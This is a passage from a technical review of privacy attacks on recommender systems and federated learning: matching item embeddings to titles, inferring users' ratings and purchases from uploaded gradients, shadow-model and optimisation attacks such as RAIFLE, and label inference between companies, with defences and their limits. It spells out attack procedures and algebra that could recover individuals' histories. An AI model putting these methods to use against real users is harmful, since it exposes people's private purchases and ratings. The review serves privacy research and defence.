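| Food (paired with Kitchen) | 0.0335 | 0.0253 | 0.0025 |
| Care | 0.0116 | 0.0086 | 0.0010 |
| Beauty | 0.0182 | 0.0138 | 0.0015 |
| OnlineRetail | 0.0538 | 0.0436 | 0.0178 |

With one neighbour, the attack scores 8 to 13 times the crude baseline on the four Amazon datasets, but only 3 times the baseline on OnlineRetail, a British shop's purchase records. So the attack finds a real pattern, even though it identifies few buyers. Its raw score is highest on OnlineRetail mainly because the average product there has nearly 150 buyers, which makes any guess more likely to be right.

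The intercepted vectors may have little to do with that pattern. FedCRF builds its shared vectors largely from product titles, descriptions and brands, and people who buy one kind of coffee filter tend to buy others. An attacker could find a coffee filter's neighbours from the public descriptions alone. If that worked equally well, the vectors would leak nothing extra. A fair test would run the attack once with the vectors and once with only the public descriptions, and report the difference.

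The attack also needs records of which customers bought the neighbouring products, and an eavesdropper would not normally have these. FedCRF is for companies with no matched customers, so a partner's own records wouldn't supply them either. An attacker might collect some from public reviews or an earlier breach, but would then already know a good deal about the shop's customers.

Low scores on these datasets are also weak evidence about the people at greatest risk. Before training, the researchers removed every product with fewer than five interactions. This is common practice because such products are hard to recommend, but it excludes the products whose vectors depend on the fewest people.

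The attack is named after a different one in *FELLAS* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In their system, a phone sends its user's purchase list to an outside language model, which returns a vector summarising it. To hide the purchases, the phone first adds random noise to each product's text embedding and replaces the product with the one whose embedding is nearest to the result. The attacker is the company that runs the language model. For each product on the altered list, it guesses that the real purchase was the most similar product in the catalogue. Taken literally, this rule just returns the altered list, because every product is most similar to itself, unless the attacker excludes that match.

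With the default amount of noise, this attack had an F1 between 0 and 0.03 on three Amazon datasets. With a tenth as much noise, it reached 0.23 to 0.27. A second version of the attack also took into account which item vectors the phone had changed. It scored 0.56 to 0.58 at the default noise, but it still scored 0.48 to 0.52 in Yuan and colleagues' baseline, where the phone swapped purchases for random products.

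Neither version attacks item vectors that one company has learned from its customers' behaviour and sent to another. FedCRF borrowed the F1 score and the idea of guessing from the nearest neighbour.

### Matching item vectors to titles

Beková and Alves studied a different secret, the identity of the items. Many recommenders build item vectors by feeding each item's description into a text encoder, a pretrained language model that turns text into a list of numbers. A company might share these vectors under code numbers instead of titles and assume that the recipient can't tell which film each vector represents.

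The attacker collects titles or descriptions of candidate films, runs them through the same encoder, and ranks the candidates by their cosine similarity to each unlabelled vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, with 1 meaning the directions are identical.

Beková and Alves tried this with six popular encoders, which produce vectors of 384 or 768 numbers. They used the 10,000 most popular items in each of two datasets, MovieLens for films and GoodReads for books. They made some vectors from an item's title and description and others from the description alone. The attacker had either bare titles or descriptions written by a language model, not the company's own descriptions.

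As a defence, a language model rewrote the company's descriptions to keep the plot but remove names and other direct identifiers. The table shows the range of mean reciprocal ranks across the six encoders, with 1,000 candidates. A random ranking would score below 0.01.

| Text behind the vectors | Films, attacker has titles | Films, attacker has descriptions | Books, attacker has titles | Books, attacker has descriptions |
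|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | 0.95–1.00 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.73–0.95 | 0.60–0.93 |
| Description only | 0.78–0.92 | 0.70–0.82 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.44–0.71 |
| Rewritten description | 0.12–0.17 | 0.43–0.51 | 0.28–0.41 | 0.43–0.51 |

When a film's vector included its title, an attacker with a list of titles almost always ranked the right one first. Larger catalogues weakened the attack only slightly. It still scored 0.91 to 0.99 with 5,000 films, and adding up to 3,000 films that the company didn't carry made little difference.

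Rewriting the descriptions worked well against an attacker who had only film titles, but much less well against one who had descriptions. The plot itself is often distinctive enough to identify the film. On books, with one of the six encoders, the attacker with descriptions scored slightly higher after rewriting (0.46) than before (0.44). Beková and Alves also found that a recommender predicted ratings less accurately and ranked films less well when it used the rewritten film descriptions.

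The attacker has to know which encoder the company used, but this is easier to guess because many companies choose from the same free models. In preliminary tests, Beková and Alves trained a small network for each candidate encoder to compress and rebuild that encoder's vectors, then checked which network rebuilt the company's vectors most accurately. This method identified the right encoder in every film and book setting they tried. It can only choose from a list of candidates, and it might fail if the company had altered the vectors first.

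These results don't carry over directly to the scheme of Gao and colleagues. Its vectors come from user behaviour, so they can't be matched to films by running titles through a text encoder. The receiver also has to know already which film each vector represents, or it couldn't use them. Text vectors contain nothing about who bought an item, so if a company sends only these, or codes computed from the same public text, identifying every item would reveal its catalogue but no customer's history.

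### Identifying people from a few ratings

Item identities become a privacy problem when the attacker also has coded user records. Suppose a shop sends an analytics firm its item vectors and a log with entries such as "customer 71 gave item 4,817 five stars". Once the firm has matched the vectors to titles, it can see which titles each customer rated, and it may be able to work out who customer 71 is.

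Beková and Alves tested that second step on MovieLens. The attacker knows a few films that the target has rated and the rating given to each. For every coded user, the attacker compares each known film's vector with the vectors of the items that user gave the same rating, and keeps the highest similarity, or zero if the user gave no item that rating. The user's score is the sum of these values, and the user with the highest score is the best match for the target.

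The target's rank improved rapidly as the attacker knew more films, and a few were often enough. Rewriting the descriptions gave users substantial protection only against an attacker who had just the titles. An attacker with descriptions could still identify people, because one uncertain match matters less when several films point to the same user.

This extends a well-known result. Using the anonymous film ratings of 500,000 Netflix subscribers, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, showed that someone who knows only a little about a subscriber can easily find that person's record, even if some of what they know is wrong. In a retrospective, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) trace the underlying idea back at least 60 years: a few facts about a person can together identify them, even if none of the facts is unique. Netflix had published the ratings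 with real film titles, but Beková and Alves's experiment suggests that replacing the titles with vectors would have made little difference.

Both attacks require a table of individual users' ratings, which a company doesn't share if it shares only item embeddings. The attacks are a reason not to send coded purchase logs with the embeddings, but they don't show that the embeddings alone can be used to identify anyone.

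### Changes from one item table to the next

An attacker can learn more about individuals by watching how item relationships change over time. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) demonstrated this with information that shops publish, such as Amazon's lists of what buyers of a product also bought. These lists seem harmless because they contain only links between items and no user data.

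The attacker starts with some of the target's purchases, perhaps from public reviews. Princeton University's *Privacy*, lecture notes on the attack, stresses that the attacker only observes and doesn't need fake accounts or purchases. When the target buys something new, the site slightly strengthens the link between that item and everything the target bought before. The new item may therefore appear or move up in the lists for those earlier purchases. If it rises in the lists for several unrelated items that the attacker knows the target owns, the most likely explanation may be that the target has just bought it.

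The researchers used public data from Amazon, Last.fm, LibraryThing and the recommendation site Hunch, and also ran the attack on a simulated recommender built from the Netflix ratings. They report on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, that changes in the recommendations could reveal individual people's purchases. In a passage that Boing Boing (2011) quoted, they also say the attack is difficult because many people use a site at once and the lists don't update immediately after a purchase.

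A company that regularly sends a partner fresh item embeddings could expose its customers in a similar way. The partner would have more information than a shopper browsing Amazon, because it could compute the exact similarity between any two items, while a public list shows only the top few. Comparing an old table with a new one also partly separates the buyers whose data is pooled in each vector. If a book had five buyers last month and has six now, the change in its vector mostly reflects the sixth, so the equation for combined purchases may reveal that one person's history.

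This attack would be harder if the company trained each table from a new random start. Training can settle on a slightly different solution each time, so the new vectors may differ from the old ones by more than a rotation. For popular items, those differences could easily be larger than the effect of one purchase. Calandrino and colleagues tested published lists, so it is still an open question how well the attack would work on successive item tables.

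### When item-only sharing is fairly safe

A single transfer of vectors for widely bought items is probably low risk. Each vector combines the histories of hundreds of people, and a partner without individual records has no obvious way to separate them. Vectors that a company computes only from public descriptions are even safer, because no customer data goes into them.

The risk is highest for rare items, which are sometimes the most sensitive ones. A self-published guide to living with a particular illness might have two buyers, and its vector could reveal much of what else they bought. The easiest precaution is to withhold any item with fewer than a minimum number of buyers. This gives up some of the benefit of Gao and colleagues' method, which they designed partly to improve recommendations for items with little data. However, the method is meant for items on which the receiver has little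 data, and the sender may have plenty.

The minimum number of buyers per item should be well above two or three. If a book has five buyers and the partner knows who four of them are and what they bought, it can subtract their contributions and is left with the fifth buyer's. The company should also send new tables rarely, and only after enough people have bought each item to hide any one buyer.

Phones that train a recommender together also send changes to item embeddings to a server. Each phone has only one user, so each update reflects a single person's data before the server combines the updates.

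## How can a server recover interactions from a device's updates?

The operator of a federated recommender's server can recover much of a user's history and embedding, sometimes from one upload, even though the server never receives either directly. This is possible because the operator chose the phone's training procedure and can rerun it with guessed data.

### Changed rows

The simplest method needs almost no computation. If a phone trains only on items its user has interacted with, the server can subtract the item table it sent from the one the phone returns, and the rows that differ identify the items in the user's history.

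Federated models that learn from text have the same leak, according to He and colleagues, because only the embeddings of words that appear in a person's writing receive updates. In recommenders, phones that learn from star ratings are especially exposed because they have both high and low ratings, so they don't need to add random items as examples of what the user dislikes.

Some new designs still have this problem. In *Learning to Collaborate via Structures* (2026), each phone uploads the embeddings of the items its user has interacted with, and the server sends back only a label for the group each item belongs to. This limits what phones can learn about each other, but the list of uploaded items still reveals the user's history to the server. *Federated Hash Projected Latent Factor Learning* (2026), which represents items with short binary codes, warns of the same leak, since an attacker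 can infer a user's complete history from the non-zero entries in their updates. Its phones split each update into random fragments that add up to the original, so the server can't tell which phone sent a fragment or which items had zeros.

Downloads can also leak interactions, because a phone that fetches only the embedding rows it needs reveals its items to the server before training starts. The protocol in *SecEmb* (2025) therefore hides both the rows a phone fetches and the rows it changes.

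### From uploaded gradients to star ratings

The changed rows show which films someone rated, and the numbers in those rows can reveal the ratings. Mi and colleagues warn that the size of a change can expose whether a rating was high or low. Size is only a rough guide, because it depends on the prediction error. If the model predicted 4.9 stars and the user gave five, the film's row barely changes. But Chai and colleagues proved that a server can work out the exact ratings.

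They consider matrix factorisation in which the phone takes one training step per round and uploads the gradient for each rated item. Leaving out the penalty term and the fixed step size, the row for item j is:

g_j = (r_j − u · v_j) u

Here r_j is the rating and v_j is the item's vector. As in ordinary matrix factorisation, each row is the user embedding u multiplied by a prediction error, so the server can work out the direction of u from any row. It can't work out u's length, because a long user embedding with small errors gives the same rows as a short one with large errors.

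For example, suppose a user has the embedding (1, 2) and has rated two films:

| Film | Vector | Rating | Prediction | Error | Uploaded row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 5 | 3 | 2 | (2, 4) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 | (−1, −2) |

The server has the films' vectors and the uploaded rows. Both rows lie along (1, 2), so the user embedding must be c × (1, 2) for some number c. The errors must then be 2/c and −1/c, and the predictions 3c and 2c. A rating is the prediction plus the error:

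rating of film 1 = 3c + 2/c

rating of film 2 = 2c − 1/c

Ratings run from one to five whole stars. A negative c would make film 1's rating negative, so c must be positive. For positive c, the first expression never falls below about 4.9, so film 1 must have five stars, which happens only when c is 1 or 2/3. If c were 2/3, film 2's rating would be −1/6, so c is 1 and the ratings are 5 and 1. The server now has the user embedding as well.

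One round will often be enough to recover the ratings when they are whole stars. Each star value fits at most two values of c, so one film leaves at most ten candidates for c, and the correct one must also give a whole-number rating for every other film. A user who has rated only one film is better protected. If that were film 2, the server could still tell that the user had rated it, but the rating could be anything from one to five stars.

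If the recorded value can be any number, such as minutes watched, the server needs a second round. After the first round, the phone also adjusts the user embedding, by adding up the item vectors multiplied by their errors and then by the step size. The server knows everything in that sum except c. With a step size of 0.1, the new embedding in the example is:

(c, 2c + 0.2/c)

The second number is 2 + 0.2/c² times the first. The server can measure this ratio because the rows of the next upload lie along the new embedding. The ratio is 2.2, so c is either 1 or −1. The server can rule out −1 because it would make both ratings negative.

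Chai and colleagues show that this works in general. They combine the two rounds into one equation whose only unknown is a single entry of the user embedding, solve it numerically and then calculate all the ratings. The penalty term doesn't protect the user, because the server knows its size and can allow for it. They prove the result mathematically but don't demonstrate the attack on real ratings, and they use the proof to argue for an encrypted version of the scheme.

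Keeping a phone from taking part in two rounds in a row, as *Federated Recommendation with Additive Personalization* (2023) recommends, probably doesn't help much against this attack. The phone's user embedding doesn't change while it sits out a round, so the server can wait for its next upload and use that with the item table it sent out for that round. If ratings are whole stars, the server may not need a second upload at all.

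More training on the phone makes the algebra harder. Many phones go through their data several times before uploading, and the user embedding changes along the way. The rows are then no longer exact multiples of one vector, so the server needs a method that handles a more complicated relationship.

### Random items as decoys

With implicit feedback, phones train on a mix of real interactions, labeled 1, and random items, labeled 0. Both change rows in the update, so the server has to work out which rows come from real interactions.

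In the simplest case the decoys hardly help. Suppose the recommender is a matrix factorisation that predicts the probability of an interaction, and the phone takes one training step. With the usual loss function for probabilities, the row for each item is:

g_j = (label − predicted probability) u

The bracket is positive for every real interaction and negative for every decoy. If the user embedding is (1, 2), a film the user watched with a predicted probability of 0.7 gives the row (0.3, 0.6), and a decoy at 0.4 gives (−0.4, −0.8). The rows therefore fall into two groups that point in opposite directions. If the server knows that phones add four decoys per real item, it can identify the smaller group as the user's history.

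A server can also identify decoys by comparing a device's uploads from several rounds. *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) attacks a system in which each device draws new decoys every time it trains, but the real items stay the same. One of the paper's datasets covers phones and accessories on Amazon, with 5,970 items and an average of 8 purchases per customer. A customer with 8 purchases would have 32 decoys. In a second round, the device would usually draw none of the same decoys again, so the items in both uploads would be almost exactly the purchases.

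Decoys would protect heavy users for a little longer. The average user in the MovieLens data has watched 106 of 1,682 films, so the phone adds 424 decoys. About 114 of them would appear again in the second round, but only about two would appear in all of the first five. These figures are calculated, not measured in an attack, and assume that the server can link a phone's uploads across rounds. A phone could block this method by keeping the same decoys in every round.

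The server can also use an item's popularity to distinguish purchases from decoys. If 1% of the Amazon customers have bought a particular phone case, it appears in about 1% of uploads as a purchase and in about 0.5% as a decoy. When the phone case appears in an upload, it is therefore a real purchase about two times in three, compared with one in five for the average row. The server can estimate popularity by counting how many phones change each row, because every item is about equally likely to be a decoy.

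### Guessing labels with a shadow model

Yuan and colleagues tried to separate real items from decoys using only one upload. They attacked two recommenders more complicated than matrix factorisation. Fed-NCF feeds the user and item embeddings into a small neural network, and Fed-LightGCN first mixes the embeddings of linked users and items. Each phone trained on its data 20 times before each upload, so no simple equation connected the rows to the labels.

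The attack relies on an observed pattern. Suppose someone trains two more models on a phone's training data, starting both from the same item table but giving each a new random user embedding. One model uses the correct labels, and the other uses the same labels with one item's label reversed. That item's vector in the phone's upload is usually closer to its vector in the model with the correct label.

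A test of this pattern used one random item from each user's training data and assumed that the attacker knew all the other labels. The attacker trained one model with each possible label for that item and chose the label whose model came closer. The chosen label was correct in 93.9% to 99.9% of cases on Fed-NCF and in 79.7% to 91.2% on Fed-LightGCN, depending on the dataset.

These figures are less impressive than they look because about four in five training items are decoys. An attacker who always guessed "decoy" would be right about 80% of the time without looking at the upload. The lowest result, for Fed-LightGCN on MovieLens, is no more accurate than that, although always guessing "decoy" would never find a real interaction. In this test, the attacker is also given nearly all the information it is trying to recover. He and colleagues credit the 2023 attack with over 90% accuracy, but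 that figure matches only the results of this proof of concept.

The full attack starts without any labels:

1. The server lists the items whose vectors changed.
2. It labels some of them at random as real, in roughly the known proportion, and the rest as decoys. Because most items are decoys, about 68 in 100 labels will be right by chance.
3. It trains a shadow model on these guessed labels.
4. It compares each item's vector in the shadow model with the uploaded one, and treats the closest 20% as correct guesses.
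5. It fixes those labels, guesses the others again, and repeats until it has found as many real items as it expects.

The server can store the upload and run the attack later. Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on films, games from the online shop Steam, and the Amazon phone accessories. They also tested a simpler attack that sorts the uploaded vectors into two clusters and treats the items in the tighter cluster as the user's history. The table gives the F1 scores.

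| Dataset | Fed-NCF, clustering | Fed-NCF, shadow model | Fed-LightGCN, clustering | Fed-LightGCN, shadow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Steam | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Amazon | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Yuan and colleagues compare these scores with random guessing, which scores about 0.20. A better baseline is to label every changed row a true interaction, which finds all the true items with a precision of one in five, for an F1 of 0.33. The shadow-model attack always beats this baseline, though only barely for Fed-LightGCN on MovieLens, while clustering never does.

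Fed-NCF clearly leaks interactions. With an F1 of 0.65, an attacker that names as many items as the user interacted with gets about 65% of them right. For a customer with 8 purchases mixed with 32 decoys, it would find about five purchases and wrongly name about three decoys.

Within MovieLens, the attack worked better on users with fewer interactions. Those users also have fewer decoys, so the proportion of real items doesn't explain the difference. The attack improved in most cases when the server knew which 10% of items were most popular, but Yuan and colleagues don't test how well the server could do using popularity without the shadow model.

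They suggest that Fed-LightGCN leaks less because its private user embeddings capture more of the user's taste, so the uploaded item vectors contain less of it. As evidence, they show that user embeddings move further from their starting values in Fed-LightGCN than in Fed-NCF. They later base a defence on this idea.

### Reconstruction as an optimisation problem

A server that guesses labels at random wastes much of the information in an upload, because a mismatch between the shadow model's vectors and the uploaded ones also indicates how to change the guesses. Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, in *RAIFLE* (2025), criticise the 2023 attack for ignoring this, and blame its poor results on a search that never calculates how each guess affects the update.

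In principle, a server could try every possible set of labels and keep the one that best reproduces the upload. For 8 purchases among 40 items, there are about 77 million possible sets, and each requires a separate training run. For a typical MovieLens user, there are far too many for any computer to try.

RAIFLE treats each label as a number that can take values between 0 and 1, so the server can improve all the guesses gradually:

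1. Start with random labels and a random user embedding.
2. Simulate the phone's training with them.
3. Measure the distance between the simulated upload and the real one.
4. Calculate how that distance would change if each label, and each number in the user embedding, were slightly higher or lower.
5. Adjust them all in the direction that reduces the distance, and repeat.

At the end, the server counts every item with a label above 0.5 as a real interaction. The fourth step uses automatic differentiation, the standard way neural network software calculates gradients. The server needs a version of the training program that accepts fractional labels, but the phones keep using the original.

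Pham and colleagues tested this on the same kind of neural recommender as Fed-NCF, with four decoys per real item. The F1 score was 0.983 on MovieLens and 0.923 on Steam, compared with 0.593 and 0.671 for the 2023 attack.

The server succeeds here because it receives far more numbers than it has to find. For a user with 106 films and 424 decoys, it has to find 530 labels and a user embedding of 64 numbers. The upload includes a 64-number embedding for each item, or nearly 34,000 numbers in total. The phone also uploads changes to the neural network, but Pham and colleagues report that the server doesn't need them.

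Pham and colleagues also measured how often the attack scored a real interaction above a decoy, where 0.5 is random guessing. The median across Steam users was 1.000, but the mean was 0.960 with a standard deviation of 0.190. So most users had essentially no privacy, but the attack did worse than guessing for a small group.

The comparison with the 2023 attack isn't perfectly fair. Pham and colleagues took that attack's scores from the earlier paper, which used a different version of the Steam data. Their version has 12,393 users with about 10 games each, while the earlier one has 3,753 with about 31. They also gave the model random starting values before attacking each user, which resembles the first round of training. An attack might do less well on a nearly trained model. Still, the gap on MovieLens is so large that better optimisation probably explains much of it.

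### Altering the items

The attacks so far assume an honest-but-curious server. RAIFLE also has an active version, in which the server changes the numbers or pictures that describe the items it sends out, so that each item leaves a more distinctive trace in the update. One method replaces these features with random noise, and another gives different items different sets of active features.

Pham and colleagues tested this attack on learning to rank, in which a search engine learns from clicks how to order its results. The phone uploads one set of changes to a shared model, and the effects of all the clicked and unclicked results are mixed together in it. They did not need the attack for the recommender, because every item already has its own row in the upload. Recommenders that use a shared model to score items from their descriptions or pictures, with no separate row for each item, could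 be open to the same attack.

The table shows results on two search datasets with simulated clicks. The score is the chance that a clicked result ranks above an unclicked one.

| Search data | Model | Original features | Altered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 features, 16 searches per user | Linear | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 46 features, 16 searches per user | Neural network | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 136 features, 48 searches per user | Linear | 0.50 | 0.80 |
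| 136 features, 48 searches per user | Neural network | 0.50 | 0.91 |

These are the hardest settings, because each user sees many more results than there are features. With the original features, the attack performs about as well as guessing in three of the four rows. With altered features, it recovers most clicks, and nearly all of them in the second row.

The attack works only if the server controls most of the features. When Pham and colleagues let the server alter only half of them, the neural network's score on the larger dataset stayed at 0.50. On the smaller dataset, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

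Another test used images, where the phone extracts the features itself and the server can only make subtle changes to the images. The largest improvement in the attack's score was from 0.775 to 0.924. With linear models, the changes made little difference and sometimes made the attack slightly worse.

Altered features also make the shared model worse, which could reveal the tampering. In one test, ranking quality fell by about 5% to 10% when 20% to 40% of users received random features. A server that targeted only a few people would do much less damage, and it could also discard their updates. Users might compare the features they receive, but that is difficult when they see different items, and it fails if the server sends everyone the same altered version.

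### Hidden user embeddings

Standard reconstruction attacks assume that the attacker can see the whole model, but in these recommenders the user embedding stays on the phone. *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that reconstructions fail for this reason. When the embedding is hidden, different data can fit the same gradient, so the search can settle on the wrong data.

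Deng and colleagues' attack, MGradInv, searches for data that would reproduce the gradients from several training steps at once. This is the numerical counterpart of the second round in Chai and colleagues' proof. Each further gradient adds equations without necessarily adding unknowns, because the server can calculate how a guessed user embedding would have changed between steps. Deng and colleagues found that the extra gradients reduced reconstruction errors and kept the search from getting stuck on wrong answers.

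Pham and colleagues got nearly perfect results from a single upload, even though the user embedding was hidden there too. A phone in their test went through its data 20 times before uploading, so the upload combined the effects of many gradients. That may have supplied some of the constraints that Deng and colleagues get from separate steps.

Deng and colleagues also found that the attack works best early in training and becomes less effective as the model converges. This fits the algebra, because prediction errors shrink as the model improves and the rows shrink with them. The finding suggests that RAIFLE's recommender results, which come from freshly initialised models, are close to the worst case for users. The later decline protects users only partly, because the server can keep the early uploads.

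The attack still had a clear effect when the gradients were up to 230 training steps apart. This is further evidence that skipping a round isn't enough to protect a phone's user.

### Attacks that use other people's data

The attacks above use the target's uploads and the server's knowledge of the training procedure. CiCo-MIA, which Chen and colleagues published in 2026, also uses the interaction data of several participants. According to He and colleagues, the attacker trains a shadow recommender on those data to imitate the real one. The attacker then uses a causal graph, a diagram of which interactions influence which others, to estimate how much of the apparent evidence for an interaction has other causes. For example, a film's vector might suggest that someone watched it when they had instead watched several similar films. Removing such effects should reduce false positives.

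The attack's main weakness is that it needs records from several users, which are some of the data the system is supposed to hide. An attacker could perhaps get them from staff accounts, fake users or people who agree to share their histories, but these groups may not resemble the target. He et al. caution that the attack may depend on how representative the data are. They also report that the attack keeps about 30% of its original performance when users add noise to their updates.

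### What each attacker must know

| Attack | What the server needs besides one upload from the target |
|---|---|
| Changed rows | The item table it sent out |
| Chai and colleagues | The step size and penalty, and a second upload unless ratings are whole stars |
| Yuan and colleagues | The model's design, the learning rate and the proportion of decoys |
| Pham and colleagues, original features | The model's design and training settings |
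| Pham and colleagues, altered features | The same, plus control over most item features |
| Deng and colleagues | Gradients from further training steps |
| CiCo-MIA | Interaction data from several participants |

A server can easily meet most of these requirements because it designs the model and sends the training settings to the phones. He and colleagues question whether the 2023 attack would work for an attacker who knew less, and point in particular to its reliance on the proportion of decoys. A phone could hide that proportion by secretly choosing its own number of decoys. This would do little against RAIFLE, which scores each item separately and doesn't require the number of real items.

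Control over item features is a stronger assumption, but Pham and colleagues argue that it is realistic. A search engine or shop prepares the items it shows and has ordinary business reasons to experiment with the items' features. It also knows which items it sent to whom, and the cryptography that could hide this takes too many resources for most large systems. The attack takes little computation. In the picture tests, it recovered one user's interactions with 4,096 images in about 20 seconds on a single graphics card.

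## What leaks when two companies train one model on the same users?

In vertical federated learning, two companies exchange an embedding and a gradient for every matched record, and both can leak private data. In the advertising example, the publisher can often work out from the gradients who bought something. The advertising platform may also be able to reconstruct the publisher's data from the embeddings, though the main tests of this used bank, credit and census records.

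### One training step

In the FedAds data from Wei and colleagues, the publisher is a mobile app that shows ads. The platform bids for the ad space in real time, based on its estimate of how likely the user is to buy after clicking. Each record is one click. The publisher has 7 features for it, including which ads the user clicked before, and the platform has 16, including the user's past purchases. The platform also has the label y, which is 1 if the user bought the advertised item within 24 hours and 0 otherwise. This label is itself interaction data, because a 1 records a purchase by that user. Only 0.6% of the clicks led to a purchase.

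Once the companies have privately matched their records, the publisher sends the platform an embedding h (32 numbers in FedAds) for each click. The platform combines h with its own embedding, predicts the probability p of a purchase and compares p with y to get the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was. It then sends back the gradient g, which shows how the loss would change if each number in h were slightly higher. Each company then adjusts its own half of the model.

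Wei and colleagues measure the benefit by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random buyer above a random non-buyer. The platform's features alone gave an AUC of 0.609, and adding the publisher's raised it to 0.620. Wei and colleagues say even a 0.3% gain can count as large in this industry.

### How gradients reveal who bought

If the platform's half ends in a single layer after the two embeddings meet, as it does in FedAds, the gradient has a simple form:

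g = (p − y) w

Here w is the list of weights that the platform applies to the publisher's embedding. Suppose w is (2, −1) and the model gives two clicks the same 1% chance of a purchase:

| Click | p − y | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No purchase | 0.01 | (0.02, −0.01) |
| Purchase | −0.99 | (−1.98, 0.99) |

A buyer's gradient points in the opposite direction from a non-buyer's and is 99 times as long. The publisher can identify the buyers without knowing w, because the gradients fall into two groups and the buyers are the smaller one. A phone's random decoys fail for the same reason when the phone takes only one training step.

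With more layers on the platform's side, w varies from click to click, so the gradient's direction becomes a less reliable clue. Its length is still a good clue because purchases are rare. The model almost always predicts that the user won't buy, so its errors are much larger for buyers. *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier attack that inferred labels from the length and direction of gradients with an AUC of almost 1.0.

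### How embeddings reveal who bought

The publisher can also infer purchases from the embeddings it calculates itself. At the start of training, these embeddings are not specifically related to purchases. But each gradient adjusts the publisher's half of the model to make its embeddings more useful for predicting purchases, so the embeddings of buyers gradually separate from those of non-buyers.

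Sun and colleagues tested this on about 45 million advertising records from the company Criteo. The publisher had all the features, and the platform had only the labels. For each batch of 8,192 embeddings, the attacker subtracts the average embedding from each one and finds the direction in which the results vary most. It then scores each embedding by how far it lies from the average along that direction, splits the scores into two clusters and labels the smaller cluster as buyers. The attacker needs to know only that buyers are the minority, not the outcome of any click.

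The attack reached an AUC of about 0.78, roughly the same as the joint model's own predictions. Sun and colleagues found that the model's accuracy set an upper limit on the attack's accuracy in their tests. The publisher therefore gains something closer to a good purchase predictor than to a list of purchases. At FedAds's purchase rate of 0.6%, an attacker with this AUC who picked the 0.6% of clicks that seemed most likely to have led to purchases would be right about 7 times in 100, or 12 times as often as by chance. This estimate assumes that the scores of buyers and non-buyers follow bell curves of equal width. The gradients reveal much more, because the platform calculates them from the real labels.

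Protecting the gradients doesn't protect the embeddings. When the platform added carefully chosen noise to its gradients, the attack on the embeddings still had an AUC of about 0.75. Flipping some labels at random before training gave a similar result.

### The distance-correlation defence

Sun and colleagues' own defence discourages the model from separating buyers in the first place. It uses distance correlation, which measures whether records with similar embeddings also tend to have the same label. For each batch, the platform:

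1. lists the distance between every pair of embeddings, and between every pair of labels (0 if they match, 1 if they don't);
2. centres each table of distances, by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average, to get tables A and B;
3. calculates dCor = mean(AB) / √(mean(AA) × mean(BB)), multiplying the tables entry by entry.

The result is zero only if the embeddings and labels are statistically independent. The platform then trains the model to minimise:

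prediction loss + α log(dCor)

A larger α gives more weight to privacy. With α between 0.002 and 0.005, the attack's AUC fell to around 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Larger values reduced accuracy more. At 0.04, the model's AUC was 0.715 if the platform's half had three layers and 0.585 if it had one.

However, the embeddings must still contain information about the labels. The platform had no features of its own in this test, so it predicted from the publisher's embeddings alone. With α at 0.003, a platform with a single layer still reached an AUC of 0.777. The defence seems to have put the information in a form that the clustering attack misses but a small trained classifier can use. A publisher that knew the outcomes of enough clicks could probably train such a classifier. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows the overall purchase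 rate but no individual outcomes, and they test the defence only against their own attack.

FedAds tested three other defences, all of which alter the gradients, against a similar clustering attack. They reduced the attack's AUC by 5.7% to 24.7%. Wei and colleagues don't give the attack's AUC without a defence, but it must have been at least 0.66 if the best defence left the attack no worse than guessing. All three defences also lowered the joint model's AUC to 0.601 or 0.602. The platform got 0.609 without the publisher, so at those settings it would have predicted purchases better by not collaborating.

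### When label inference fails

*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues from tests on five image datasets that some attacks on embeddings may work mainly because the attacker's data already group by label. Handwritten sevens look alike, for instance, so their embeddings can form a cluster even if the sender's half of the model has learned little about the labels. To test this, the researchers kept the images but changed the labels, for example from the digit itself to whether it was odd or even.

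They conclude that the high accuracy of these attacks is largely an illusion, but their scores are easy to misread. On handwritten digits, the clustering attack scored 85.5% when the label was the digit itself and 17.0% when the label was whether the digit was odd or even. They rescaled the second score so that random guessing would get 10% on both tasks, which makes 20% the highest possible score on the odd-or-even task. The 17.0% therefore means that the attack got 85% of the labels right, where guessing would get 50%.

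The results on photographs of house numbers are better evidence. On the same kind of scale, the clustering attack's score fell from 20.5% to 9.6%, slightly worse than guessing. An attacker that fine-tuned its half of the model on a few labelled examples did better, but its score still fell from 64.5% to 14.5%.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that each layer contains at least as much information about the label as the layer before it. The proof assumes that the label depends on the data only through the model's layers. That assumption is false for a real purchase, and no layer of the publisher's half can contain more information about the purchase than the publisher's data do. Later layers probably just make the information easier to extract.

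Their idea suggests a defence in which the attacker's half of the model has fewer layers and the other half has more. On the house-number data, moving three layers cut the clustering attack's accuracy from 73.0% to 20.5% with almost no effect on the joint model. It helped much less against the attacker with labelled examples, whose accuracy fell from 83.9% to 64.5%.

The gradients can still leak labels in advertising. Liu and colleagues found that attacks which sort gradients by class did poorly even on handwritten digits, but an attack that infers the label from a gradient's sign was almost unaffected. They consider this attack impractical because the attacker has to see the gradient of the final score, and because it generally works only with two classes. *LEA* (2026), which presents another label inference attack, also lists the attacks based on gradient length and direction as two-class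 methods. But purchase prediction has two classes, and with a single layer on the platform's side, the publisher's gradient is a multiple of the final score's gradient.

### Reconstructing the publisher's features

In the opposite attack, the platform tries to recover the publisher's features, such as which ads a user clicked. Giving the publisher's half fewer layers could also make this attack easier, because the embeddings would then be closer to the raw data.

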